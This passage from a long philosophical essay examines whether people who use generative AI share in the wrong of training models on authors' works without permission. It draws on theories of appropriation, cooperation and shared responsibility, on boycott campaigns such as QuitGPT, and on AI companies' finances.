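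Even if the principle is right, it gives users a reason to pay rather than to stop using generative AI. A user who gave $50 a year to a fund for struggling writers would have done about as much as the principle could require, and could keep using AI to check for typos.

### Stolen goods

The article from DataEthics argued that people who use generative AI become complicit in digital theft, even if their employers expect them to use it. The web address of the Danish original refers to these users as "digital receivers of stolen goods".

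Receiving stolen silver is wrong largely because the receiver is keeping it from its owner. The receiver can put this right by giving it back. Butt points out that legal systems differ on buyers who didn't know the goods were stolen. Some make the buyer return them without compensation, and others let her keep them. A buyer who did know has a much weaker case.

Bartz isn't missing a book, however, so the woman with the laptop has nothing to return. Bartz doesn't seem to have a claim on the woman's copy of Llama as proceeds of the theft, either. Barry and Wiens imagine a thief who keeps John's car and gives his own old car to Susan. If John can't recover his car from the thief, he can claim the old one from Susan, because it came out of the wealth the thief owes him. But giving the woman a copy of Llama didn't make Meta poorer, and it is just as able to pay Bartz as before.

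The comparison with stolen goods is much stronger if the model's weights contain *The Lost Night*. Deleting the model would then be the closest equivalent to returning the book. A subscriber to a closed service could receive stolen goods only in the form of copied text in the answers.

### Approving of what the company did

Catholic moralists had worked for centuries on cooperation, in which one person's act contributes to another person's wrong. In *Appropriation of Evil*, the lawyer and theologian Kaveny (2000) argued that they had neglected the reverse, which she called appropriation, in which someone uses the results of a wrong that another person has already committed. A shopper might buy a cheap dress made by exploited children, or an employee might accept a promotion that is available only because the company unfairly fired a colleague.

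The danger for appropriators is to their own characters, because they don't help the wrongdoer to act. In the worst case, which Kaveny calls ratification, they use the results as if the wrongful act had been their own. More often they get used to the benefit and start to think better of the wrong that produced it. Kaveny imagines a wounded soldier who follows a comrade, "Rambo", to safety along a path that Rambo clears by breaking the laws of war. If Rambo's conscience began to trouble him halfway, the soldier would find it almost impossible to encourage him to heed it.

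Many people who rely on a chatbot every day have probably hoped that the authors suing its maker would lose in court. A user who tells authors to stop complaining because the tool is so handy comes close to ratifying Meta's use of their work without permission. That is not true of a user who thinks Meta should have asked, says so, and would accept losing the model if a court ordered its deletion.

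This principle is probably the best answer to the timing problem, since people can approve of things that are long over. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* notes that "complicity" can include endorsing other people's past choices. But people who have never used a chatbot can also think that the authors deserved no say. Under this principle, the wrong lies mostly in the attitude, and use is wrong only where it expresses or reinforces that attitude.

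Some acts involve both appropriation and cooperation. In another of Kaveny's examples, a man steals a rare medicine for his sick wife. If she takes it, she uses the results of the theft and may also encourage him to steal more. A subscriber likewise uses the results of a company's wrong and may encourage the company to repeat it. The offline user also uses the results but gives far less encouragement, because Meta barely notices her.

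### LaBossiere's argument about doing business with thieves

The philosopher Michael LaBossiere illustrates Dungeons & Dragons products with AI-generated pictures and thinks it is wrong to do so. In a blog post from August 2026, LaBossiere argued roughly as follows:

1. AI companies train image generators on artists' pictures without permission, and this is theft. (LaBossiere grants this for the sake of argument.)
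2. It is wrong to do business knowingly with a company that steals.
3. LaBossiere knows that AI companies steal, and does business with them.
4. LaBossiere is therefore doing wrong.

The second step has consequences far beyond AI. By one estimate, 2.4 million workers in ten American states lose about $8 billion a year because employers pay them less than the minimum wage. Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without its customers' permission and agreed to pay $3 billion. If LaBossiere is right, nearly all Americans do wrong nearly every time they shop, because they can hardly avoid dealing with companies that steal from somebody.

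LaBossiere accepts this conclusion, but it doesn't mean that critics of AI pictures should be quiet, because they are right about the pictures whatever else they buy. People can also refuse to take part in some wrongs without avoiding all of them. LaBossiere eats meat, despite thinking that wrong too, but won't eat veal or do business with Wells Fargo. LaBossiere thinks the larger problem is an economic system that allows companies to steal.

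This is more candid than most defences of AI art, but the principle seems both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because it makes no distinction between a supermarket that underpays its cashiers and a shop that sells stolen bicycles. Both shops are thieves, but only the bicycle shop's customers take home stolen goods. The principle would also condemn subscribing to a model trained entirely on licensed works if the company cheated its cleaners. It is too narrow because the woman with the laptop paid Meta nothing and sends it nothing, so she doesn't do business with it in any ordinary sense. LaBossiere first calls using such a model involvement in theft, then generalises to doing business with thieves, but these aren't the same thing when the model is a free download.

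A principle that rules out almost every purchase also gives people little help in deciding which ones to give up. A narrower principle might be that people shouldn't pay for something whose making depended on theft if they can easily get a decent alternative. People could still buy most groceries under that principle, but LaBossiere's pictures would be harder to justify, since there are plenty of public-domain engravings of dragons and many illustrators who would like the work.

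LaBossiere also complains that Anthropic can still use the stolen books after its $1.5 billion settlement. His complaint is only half right, because the company had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models.

### Nazi experiments, Henrietta Lacks and vaccines

Scientists and patients faced the timing problem long before there were language models, and the older cases help to show which features matter.

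At the Dachau concentration camp, Nazi doctors put prisoners in icy water to study how cold kills people and how to revive them. Many of the prisoners died. Researchers have argued ever since whether anyone may use the data, whose scientific value is also in doubt. Using it can't encourage the Nazis, but Kaveny thinks using such data is extremely difficult to justify, even for researchers who detest Nazism. The data was exactly what the experimenters wanted, nobody could have obtained it without the cruelty, and modern researchers would use it for much the same immediate purpose.

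Part of this applies to Llama. Meta wanted a working model, and the woman uses it as Meta intended. But the makers of Comma built a roughly comparable model with permission, so such a model can be built without the wrong. The much larger difference is that the Nazi doctors tortured and killed people. If they had copied their figures from a fisherman's notebook without asking him, hardly anyone would object to a hypothermia researcher using them today. Most of the horror comes from how terrible the wrong was, and it would be a mistake to rely on that horror in an argument about copying novels.

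The case of Henrietta Lacks is a closer parallel. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took tumour cells from Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without asking whether researchers could use them. She died that year. The cells kept multiplying, laboratories around the world grew copies, and companies sold them, while her family received nothing for decades. As with the books, nobody asked permission, the copies spread easily and many people benefited.

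Yet few people think that a biology student who looks at these cells through a microscope is wronging the Lacks family. The family's complaints were mainly against institutions and companies, and the remedies came mainly from them too. In 2013 the US National Institutes of Health gave family members a say in who may use genetic data from the cells, and in 2023 Lacks's estate settled a lawsuit against Thermo Fisher Scientific, a company that sold products made from them. This supports the common view that responsibility falls mostly on those who take and sell, and much less on those who use. The comparison is imperfect because the cells all come from one woman, whereas nobody could say how much an AI's correction of a typo owes to Bartz's writing. Medical research is also a stronger justification than tidying an essay.

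The most carefully argued case concerns vaccines. Makers of some Covid-19 vaccines used cell lines descended from tissue taken in two twentieth-century abortions. The Catholic Church regards abortion as a grave wrong, and many Catholics wanted to know whether they could accept the vaccines. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's doctrinal office, answered in its *Note on the morality of using some anti-Covid-19 vaccines* (2020).

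The answer relies on an old distinction between formal and material cooperation. In formal cooperation, the helper intends the wrong, as an end or as a means, and this is never permissible. In material cooperation, the helper contributes without intending the wrong. Whether that is permissible depends on how closely the help is connected to the wrong, how serious the wrong is, and how good a reason the helper has. Not intending the wrong isn't always enough to excuse the helper. Kaveny cites a 1679 papal ruling against the view that a servant who only wants to keep his job may carry the ladder his master will use to reach a young woman he intends to rape.

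Vatican News (2020) reported the congregation's conclusion that using the vaccines isn't formal cooperation in the abortions. The note called it remote, passive material cooperation, and allowed it where people faced a grave danger and couldn't get a vaccine with no link to abortion. A related document from the Holy See Press Office (2020) quotes a 2008 instruction, which held that there are "differing degrees of responsibility" and that grave reasons may justify using such material. Some Catholic writers accept the result but reject the reasoning, because they think nobody can cooperate in an evil that is already complete. Kaveny's idea of appropriation would fit their view better.

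The vaccine case resembles offline use in two ways. The cell lines can keep growing without another abortion, just as people can keep copying Llama without further training. The patient also doesn't intend the abortion, just as the woman with the laptop doesn't intend the piracy. But nobody had an abortion to make a vaccine, whereas Meta copied the books to make a model. The need for the vaccine was also greater, because patients faced grave danger in a pandemic and the woman only risks punctuation errors.

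By the Vatican's standard, then, she seems to lack a good enough reason. But the reason has to be proportionate to the wrong, and even a stern critic of AI companies would presumably consider copying a novel far less serious than the Church considers abortion. Convenience may be reason enough when the wrong is so much smaller and the user's connection to it is so remote.

Cory Doctorow's two examples are not equally strong by the same standards. The owner of a radio inherits no wrong from Shockley's racism under any of the five principles. People who launch satellites with the descendants of von Braun's slave-built rockets are appropriators in Kaveny's sense, but paid workers could have built the same rockets, just as Meta could have trained the same model on purchased books. The rockets are therefore a fair comparison for someone who objects to the piracy, but a weaker one for someone who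 objects to the training, because buying the books wouldn't have removed that wrong.

### Paying the authors afterwards

If the company compensates its victims, its users may owe them nothing. In one of Barry and Wiens's cases, Bill steals John's car, sells it and gives the money to Susan, who doesn't know about the theft. John then gets full compensation from Bill. Barry and Wiens conclude that Susan owes John nothing, although she still has the money. They reach the same conclusion about the law firm. Once a court has made the firm compensate the women and reform its practices, the promoted men are still better off because of the discrimination, but they owe its victims nothing further.

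The Anthropic settlement did something similar for the piracy, so a Claude subscriber who worried only about the pirated books has less to worry about than she did in 2024. Meta has reached no such settlement with the thirteen authors who sued it, and Anthropic's payment to Bartz doesn't resolve any claim she may have against Meta. On this point, the woman who runs Llama offline is in a worse position than the subscriber, who otherwise seems more involved in every way.

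But the settlement covers only some of the pirated books, and it doesn't pay for the training. Most of the owners it covers claimed their money, but accepting damages for a wrong doesn't mean agreeing to it.

Payment may also fail to discourage the next wrong if it is less than the wrong brings in. LaBossiere makes this complaint about corporate fines in general. Anthropic's $1.5 billion is less than 2% of what it raised from its share sale in November 2026. But buying the 482,460 books at an assumed $20 a copy would have cost under $10 million, so the company paid roughly 150 times the price. That gives the next company a strong reason to buy its books, but no reason to ask the authors for permission.

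So later payment can cancel what users owe for benefiting from the piracy, if it meets the authors' claims. It can't change the attitude of a user who never thought the authors had a complaint, and it doesn't show that people who used the model before the payment were right to use it.

### Responsibility for changing the system

All of these principles concern who should be blamed, or should pay, for a particular wrong. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) starts instead from the system that keeps producing such wrongs. It draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's work on clothing made in sweatshops. No single shopper causes the conditions in a sweatshop, and each company can blame competition or its suppliers. Young argued that everyone whose actions help keep such a system going shares a responsibility to change it.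 This includes shoppers, companies, governments and even the exploited workers, who know the conditions best and have the strongest motive to organise. People with more power have more of this responsibility, which concerns what they should do next rather than what they deserve for the past.

Buddeberg finds the working conditions of data labellers in East Africa and South-East Asia strikingly similar to those in Young's sweatshops, but notes two differences that matter for users. Very few people know how much human labour goes into AI systems, partly because companies conceal it. AI is also becoming almost impossible to avoid, whereas shoppers in rich countries could easily buy fewer cheap clothes. Buddeberg also adopts the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that people are jointly responsible for discovering such problems and discussing them in public, even before anyone has assigned the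 task of solving them.

The timing problem doesn't arise here, because nobody is accusing the user of causing the training. Working offline doesn't exempt her either, since she still benefits from the system and can still help to change it. Buddeberg's examples mostly concern labour and the power of large companies, but the approach extends naturally to authors whom nobody asked for permission to use their work.

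However, it does little to settle whether she should use the typo checker. If users, governments, companies and labellers are all responsible, calling a user responsible doesn't distinguish innocent uses from guilty ones, and Buddeberg isn't trying to distinguish them. The remedies Buddeberg discusses are collective, and include international trade unions, stricter regulation, higher taxes on AI companies and firms in which workers have more say. Buddeberg admits that the companies' power makes success doubtful, but argues that people have a duty to oppose injustice even when they may well fail.

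Deleting Llama from one laptop would do very little for Bartz or for a labeller in Nairobi. The woman would probably help them more by supporting the labellers' association, or a law that makes developers ask authors before using their work. As a citizen, she would have some reason to support these even if she stopped using Llama to proofread.

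## Whether one person's use or refusal makes a difference

A university has more influence over AI companies than one person does, since it can change the habits of thousands of students with a single rule. But in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, de Fine Licht (2025) doubts that even a university can do much about the harms of generative AI by itself. He examines the moral arguments for banning or heavily restricting students' use of it and divides these arguments into two kinds.

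A difference-making argument is that a university's own choice makes some harm measurably worse. A participation argument is that it shouldn't take part in a harmful practice even if staying out would change nothing, for instance because taking part endorses the practice.

De Fine Licht thinks the arguments that one university's choice makes a difference are too weak. Companies train general-purpose models for everybody, and would train them whatever one university did. Training GPT-4 took about as much electricity as 2,000 American households use in a year, in a country with some 145 million homes. Students' chatbot use might add to a local water shortage, because data centres need cooling, but a ban wouldn't help if students carried on in secret. He thinks other universities might copy MIT or Harvard if they permitted AI use, but would hardly copy a less famous university.

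He finds the participation arguments too demanding. Computers contain minerals whose mining exploits workers and damages the land, so a university that refused to take part in any such practice would have to give up computers too. He adds that AI doesn't require low pay, and that a university could use the technology while pressing companies to behave better.

The comparison with computers is an effective objection to the view that taking part in a harmful practice is always wrong. It is less effective against someone who weighs what would be lost by staying out, because no modern university could function without computers, but every university managed without chatbots until late 2022.

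De Fine Licht would rather see universities act together. AI companies want them as customers and recruit their graduates, so a group of universities could demand decent pay for data labellers, perhaps with more success than with computer makers. He thinks universities plausibly have a duty to work against exploitation, even if none of them has a duty to ban chatbots.

### Applying the argument to scraping

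De Fine Licht says similar reasoning applies to arguments about scraping, and cites Goetze's paper on AI art as an example. He doesn't develop the point, and only part of the reasoning applies to those arguments.

The argument that one person's choice makes no difference also applies to generative AI, and it is even stronger for scraping than for electricity. Each question to a chatbot uses a little more power but adds nothing to the works the developer has already copied. A university could affect scraping only by helping to pay for the next model.

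The case against participation applies less well to computers. It is very hard to buy a computer with no exploitation in its history, whereas researchers have already trained a language model, Comma, on permitted text. Universities already make this kind of distinction when their libraries refuse to stock pirated textbooks but keep their computers.

De Fine Licht also suggests that universities could pay to offset the carbon emissions from AI. That makes sense because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Offsetting wouldn't work for training on novels without consent, because paying a willing novelist does nothing for one who refused.

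His proposal for joint pressure is best suited to scraping. Universities employ many of the people whose papers and books developers train on, and the universities could together refuse to buy from any developer that doesn't license its training data.

### A small chance of a large effect

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that contributing to a harm can be wrong even if nobody notices the difference one person makes. In his well-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of any one button, but together the torturers cause agony, and Parfit thought that each of them acts wrongly.

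Some harms from generative AI are spread across so many people that nobody notices their share. Suppose someone uploads an AI-generated album to a streaming service that pays a million musicians from a shared pool, and uses fake listeners to earn $100. Each musician loses an average of a hundredth of a cent and never notices, but the uploader has still taken $100 from them in total.

Subscriptions are different because a company decides to train bigger models in large steps, not with each new subscriber, so most subscribers probably have no effect on training. The usual reply is to look at the expected effect, which is the sum of the possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers have discussed this mostly with regard to meat. Buying one chicken almost never changes how many chickens a farm raises, but occasionally a purchase triggers an order for an extra batch.

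Here is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. An AI company charges $240 a year and adds $10 million to its yearly training budget for every 100,000 subscribers it gains. A new subscriber doesn't know how close the company is to the next step, so she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering it:

expected effect = 1/100,000 × $10,000,000 = $100 a year

The subscriber will almost certainly change nothing, but on average she adds as much to training as if $100 of her subscription went straight into the training budget. De Fine Licht replies to arguments of this kind that the chance of one university affecting the outcome is too small to justify a ban. That reply is incomplete, because a tiny chance can still matter if the effect is large enough.

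The philosopher Mark Budolfson has a better objection. Supply chains contain buffers, such as waste and spare stock, which absorb small changes in demand before they reach the producer. A shop that throws away a few chickens every week won't order fewer because one customer becomes a vegetarian. Her chance of triggering a change may be far below the average that the simple calculation assumes.

To add a buffer to the example, suppose that the company has plenty of cash and cuts its training budget by $10 million only if it ends the year at least 100,000 subscribers short of its forecast. Its forecasts are good. There is a 1% chance that it will fall short by somewhere between 50,000 and 150,000, with every number in that range equally likely, and no chance of a bigger shortfall. One more cancellation then matters only if the company would otherwise be exactly 99,999 short:

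expected effect = 1/100 × 1/100,000 × $10,000,000 = $1 a year

The buffer reduces one person's expected effect from $100 to $1, but it protects the company only while few people leave. If an extra 200,000 subscribers cancelled together, they would almost certainly force the $10 million cut, an average effect of $50 per person. Budolfson's objection therefore applies much more strongly to people who cancel alone than to an organised boycott.

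The chance that one cancellation matters also depends on how predictable subscribers are. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School working paper based on the card payments of 174 million consumers. The four providers in the study kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year, and switching rose sharply around major model releases. One cancellation is hard to notice among so many, but this much turnover should also make forecasts worse. If the company could easily end up near a threshold, each subscriber's chance of pushing it across moves back towards 1 in 100,000.

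The Harvard researchers also found that consumers increasingly see ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as close substitutes, so someone who cancels one may pay for another. Switching achieves something if she objects to a particular company, but if she objects to training on people's works without permission, she has probably moved her money from one developer that does it to another.

### Who pays for AI

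In the power argument, Bowman excuses most users on the grounds that their use gives the industry no power. Bowman supported this in March 2026 by claiming that investors and lenders, not its small revenue, keep the AI industry going, so it would be just as powerful if everyone on earth boycotted it. Bowman added that most subscriptions seem to lose the companies money.

This was fairly accurate for 2025. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $13 billion that year and spent $34 billion. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) describes similar accounts at Anthropic for the first half of 2025, based on documents the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. But Anthropic's position had changed completely by the following year. The last row of the table uses figures from *Anthropic*,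 by the investment research site Sacra.

| | Revenue | Costs | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $3.3 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |

Customers therefore paid for nearly everything Anthropic did in the first nine months of 2026. The company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). OpenAI fits Bowman's argument better. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it was still far from profitable (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

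Investors will matter more to Anthropic in future. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and had $147 billion available at the end of September. But investors provide such sums because they expect customers to pay even more later. If everybody stopped using AI, investors would presumably stop funding it. Bowman concedes part of this in the addendum about usage figures, and the accounts support that concession more than the original claim.

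Bowman's claim that any one person contributes little is better supported. Subscriptions, including those that businesses buy, brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The other 79% came from customers who pay for the amount they use. Over the previous twelve months, about 11,900 large customers spent roughly $2.2 million each on average, while some 40 million smaller ones averaged about $230. The average large customer therefore spent more than 9,000 times as much as the average smaller one. An employee could reduce Anthropic's revenue far more by persuading her firm not to sign a contract than by cancelling her own account.

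Whether a company loses money on a subscription depends on how the subscriber uses it. Suppose the woman with the laptop paid $20 a month for Claude and used it only to check one essay a day. If the essay were 3,000 tokens long and the list of corrections 500, each check would cost 1.1 cents at the prices Anthropic charges developers for its Sonnet 5.5 model, or about 33 cents a month. Her subscription would be very profitable for Anthropic, while a programmer who used the model all day might cost the company more than the subscription price.

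### Free accounts

People who object to a company can cost it money by using its model for free, but the amount is very small. Bowman, who has free access to some paid models through a university job, calls the cost to the industry "a small bonus". At 1.1 cents an essay, a thousand people who each checked one essay a day would cost the company about $4,000 a year.

The provider also benefits from a person's use because it may train on her conversations, depending on its terms and her settings. De Fine Licht points out that students' writing is especially valuable for training because it is human-written and high in quality. A Guardian article, excerpted in *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) on New York University's Information for Practice website, tells free users to delete the app because "your conversations still feed the machine". Free users can also bring in money because, according to Sacra, OpenAI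 has begun testing advertisements in free ChatGPT accounts.

Free users also make a company look popular. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, so one more hardly affects the total. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its staff to concentrate on short-term revenue rather than on attracting more users, so the company may care less about the total than it used to.

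Nobody outside the company can add all this up and say whether a particular free user helps or hurts it. Someone who checks one essay a day would be unwise to assume she is hurting the company, because she costs it so little that a few advertisements, or a few useful pages of her writing, might easily make up for the expense.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

QuitGPT, the largest boycott of an AI company in 2026, objected to the conduct of OpenAI and its executives, not to training data. It began after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. It grew quickly at the end of February, when Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the whistleblowing charity Psst.org, the organisers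 demand that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and that the company refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control.

It is hard to say how many people took part because the published numbers count different things. At the start of March, QuitGPT claimed that over 1.5 million people had taken action, but Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, explains that this included people who had only shared a post or signed up on the website. In June the campaign said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). In the Psst.org interview, the organisers said that 4.5 million people had joined through social media and a petition, and estimated that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations. If both figures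 are right, fewer than one in twenty of those who joined cancelled a subscription because of the campaign, though many of the others may never have had one.

At an assumed $20 a month, 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or about 0.1% of its revenue at its late-2026 rate. The organisers also claimed to have reduced the company's market value by $1.5 billion. This can only be an estimate, because OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock exchange. Psst.org noted that it hadn't verified the figures.

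Other effects were easier to see. The organisers said that ChatGPT's uninstall rate rose by almost 600% after the Pentagon deal, and that Sam Altman told his staff he had handled the deal badly. Claude reached first place in Apple's app store, according to Bhargava (2026), in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott*. But the deal would have angered many people without any campaign, and Altman's admission didn't cancel the contract. The organisers didn't say that OpenAI had met either demand, and in June they were still urging people to delete ChatGPT, according to Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

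QuitGPT's organisers said they weren't against AI, and the campaign recommended Claude and Gemini, as well as some open-source and more private alternatives. This is sensible advice for someone who objects to OpenAI's politics, but switching to Claude would be an odd way for Andrea Bartz to protest, since she sued Anthropic for using her books to train it. Resist and Unsubscribe, a related campaign that started in February, also chose its targets for their influence over the economy and the president, and asked people to give up services such as Amazon Prime.

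One of QuitGPT's smaller efforts is closer to what de Fine Licht had in mind. According to the organisers, a supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. More than 4,000 people paying $20 a month for subscriptions would spend that much in a year.

### Doctorow against voting with your wallet

Cory Doctorow thinks people who refuse products one at a time are wasting their effort. In *Shopping isn't politics* (Pluralistic, May 2026), he argued that "voting with your wallet" gives the most votes to the richest people. Buying coffee from a pleasant independent café may improve your morning, but it won't noticeably affect Starbucks.

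Doctorow thought boycotts could succeed if they were organised. In his view, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, won their 382-day boycott of the city's buses in 1955 and 1956 because organisers arranged car pools and legal help and made clear demands. If people had only decided separately to walk to work, the boycott would have collapsed as soon as employers lost patience with them for arriving late. The boycott also left behind a movement that won other fights. People who merely shop differently, he thought, end up policing one another's purchases and scolding their allies for eating meat or using chatbots.

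The Guardian article takes nearly the opposite view of why boycotts succeed. It argues that most participants were not heroic activists, and that anyone could buy a different coffee or beer. QuitGPT's organisers likewise think that the best boycotts are narrow and easy.

QuitGPT is somewhere between these two models. It had demands, rallies and local groups, but it asked most supporters only to cancel one app and install another. They didn't need anyone to organize an alternative, because they could switch to a rival chatbot in a minute. This made the campaign easy to join, but it also limited the damage to the industry, because much of the money probably stayed in it.

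Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, share Doctorow's worry. They argue that blaming individual users distracts people from regulation, because public attention is limited. But they still value refusal, by individuals as well as groups, as long as nobody demands it.

That seems a better position than Doctorow's, because organisers need people who are willing to refuse. If every bus rider in Montgomery had reasoned that one fare made no difference, there would have been no boycott to organise. Bowman similarly argues that boycotting AI can start conversations and change minds, and that this probably matters more than withholding a few dollars a month. Writers who were furious about the Society of Authors' charter got the society to withdraw from it within a week by complaining, without having to cancel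 anything.

Doctorow's argument also assumes that people refuse in order to change something. Many do, but a novelist may avoid chatbots simply because she doesn't want to use a product made from other novelists' work without their permission. Her objection doesn't depend on whether OpenAI notices, just as a vegetarian's objection to eating meat need not depend on whether the farm notices.

### Which objections need a difference

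Objections to the companies depend most on these numbers. If a subscription is harmful because it gives a harmful company money or influence, a subscription that gives it neither is harmless. A critic of Anthropic has a stronger case against its subscribers now than in 2025, because customers now cover most of the company's costs. Neither figure applies to someone who runs Llama offline.

The objection that users' payments fund more piracy also depends on how much difference one person makes. That difference is probably even smaller here, because the Anthropic settlement already discourages piracy.

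Some objections to training without permission depend on whether one person's use has an effect, and others do not. Someone who argues that users encourage developers to train the next model on unwilling authors' books has to show that they do, and one user's encouragement is slight. Someone who argues that users benefit from the wrong, or endorse it, does not have to show an effect, because a person can do either without affecting anyone.

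The objections to the model itself divide in the same way. The objection about competition depends on how much a user publishes. The claim that the model stores unauthorised copies does not depend on numbers, because J. K. Rowling has the same complaint about an unauthorised copy of *Harry Potter* whether ten people or ten million people have one.

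## Which uses count as complicit under each view

The woman who checks her essay offline bears little blame if the wrong lies in Meta's conduct, but more if her copy of Llama contains somebody's novel. The table gives verdicts on her use and seven other kinds. Unless a row indicates otherwise, its verdicts are for a case in which the developer used people's works without permission and pirated some of them, the company behaves badly, and the user knows all this and only wants to find typos. "By benefiting" means that the use is wrong only if it is wrong to benefit from an injustice that is already over.

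| Use | Training data | Acquisition | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid closed service | Yes, if her fees help to fund more such training | By benefiting: the piracy is over | Slightly: her fee keeps the model in service | Yes: it gets her money and text |
| Its free tier | Slightly: advertising may fund more such training | By benefiting | Hardly: the provider has the copies | Slightly: it may get her text and some advertising income |
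| Open-weight model trained on pirated books, run offline | By benefiting: the training is over | By benefiting | Yes, if the weights contain works: she has her own copy | Hardly: it gets one more download |
| Licensed-data model, run offline | No: the owners agreed | No | No: any copies are authorised | No, if its makers treated people decently |
| Image generator trained on licensed stock, sold by a large company | No, if the old contracts count | No | Yes, if the picture replaces a commission | Yes: it gets her money |
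| Model trained only on one's own work | No | No | No | No |
| Paid service that an employer requires | Yes, but mainly the employer | By benefiting, and the employer gains most | Slightly, through the employer's fee | Yes, but mainly the employer |
| Buying something another person made with AI | Slightly: it encourages the seller to do it again | By benefiting, at one remove | Yes, if it replaced a person's work | Hardly: the seller pays the company |

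The table's verdicts about the model are based on stored copies for text, and on competition for pictures and purchases. Someone who thinks nobody can build a capable model using only work whose creators consented would object more strongly to every model trained on unlicensed work.

A theory of complicity matters when somebody else did the wrong and the user came along later. In some cells, the verdict depends only on the target. If every author agreed to the training, it didn't wrong them, so there is no wrong for a user to share in. If the weights on her laptop contain *Harry Potter*, the woman made an unauthorised copy herself when she downloaded them, so she can be blamed without a theory of complicity.

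Two rows are clear of complicity, or nearly so, on every view. The safer is the model trained only on one's own work, but hardly any such models exist for text. Twenty novels of 100,000 words each come to about three million tokens, whereas the makers of Comma, the model trained on permitted text, used at least a trillion. A writer who says that her model is trained on her own novels has probably given some company's model a little extra training on them, so the row for that company's model applies to her.

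A typo check is such a modest use that no row has a plain yes in all four columns. A publisher would be complicit under every view if it ordered a model in advance, knowing that the developer would pirate novels to train it, and then sold cheap imitations of those novels. It would be encouraging the piracy and the training, competing with the novelists and paying a company that behaves badly.

### The offline model trained on pirated books

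The woman with the laptop didn't help Meta with the training, but she benefits from it a little. So two people can agree about what Meta did to Andrea Bartz and still disagree about the typo check, if only one of them thinks that someone who benefits from a wrong owes something for it.

*The debt and the standard*, an essay from the newsletter Creative on Purpose, is about what people who work with AI owe and to whom. Its author works with AI and mentions the payment of about $3,000 a book. The essay compares using AI to living on land taken from its original inhabitants, which nobody can easily stop doing. The woman could delete Llama this afternoon, so her benefit is much easier to avoid, though also far smaller.

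If approving of a wrong means sharing in it, a user's opinion of how the model was trained also matters. On Pluralistic, Cory Doctorow defended copying people's works to analyse them. If he is mistaken, then on this view he is more complicit than someone who uses the same Meta model in the same way but thinks Meta should have asked permission.

### A licensed picture from a large company

Suppose a novelist self-publishes a book with a cover made in an image generator like Adobe's Firefly. If contributors' old contracts count as permission to train on their work, her use isn't complicit under the data view or the acquisition view.

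It is hard to say whether using Adobe Firefly counts as complicit. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* argues that refusing consent after a technology advances shouldn't undo consent already given, for example by obliging a developer to remove works from a trained system. That seems fair to a developer whose contributors knew what they were agreeing to, but many of Firefly's contributors didn't.

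Even when the training images are licensed, the company still gets the novelist's money, and an illustrator may still lose a commission. The licence also covers only the training. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), a paper from Sony AI, notes that people often use generators to imitate well-known artists and studios, as many did with the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli in early 2025. If the novelist types in a living illustrator's name, permission from ten thousand stock photographers doesn't cover imitating that illustrator's style.

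Someone who objects to unlicensed training will prefer the novelist's cover to the typo check by the woman with the laptop. Someone who objects to large companies will prefer the typo check, so the novelist and the woman could each sincerely call the other a hypocrite.

### Buying a novel with an AI-generated cover

A reader who buys that novel is one step further away. If the novelist paid $20 for a month's access to the generator and sold 500 copies, each reader covered four cents of the fee. Most readers wanted the story and might have bought it with a plain cover, so they hardly benefit from the picture either. They would benefit much more if a model had written the text.

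The competition objection applies to readers more directly than the other objections do, because AI-made books can displace human work only if somebody buys them. It is strongest against readers who choose a machine-written romance because it is a dollar cheaper, and weak against readers who didn't know how a book's cover was made.

If every product made with a model inherited the model's faults, a very large number of products would be affected. Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble largely from other people's software, has debated a similar rule. Thorsten Glaser proposed that a model's output could be no freer, in the sense of free software, than the model itself. *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), a reply on a Debian mailing list, objected that this would ban the Linux kernel, which is the core of the system, and the standard software for running Python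 programs. Glaser's rule was about licences rather than guilt, but a similar moral rule would have the same problem. A person who refused everything made with AI help would have to give up most computers, even if they never used a chatbot.

### Ignorance, need and pressure

People who use AI can defend themselves with an excuse or a justification. Someone who buys a bicycle without knowing it was stolen has an excuse. Someone who takes a stranger's bicycle to fetch a doctor has a possible justification, because they may have done nothing wrong.

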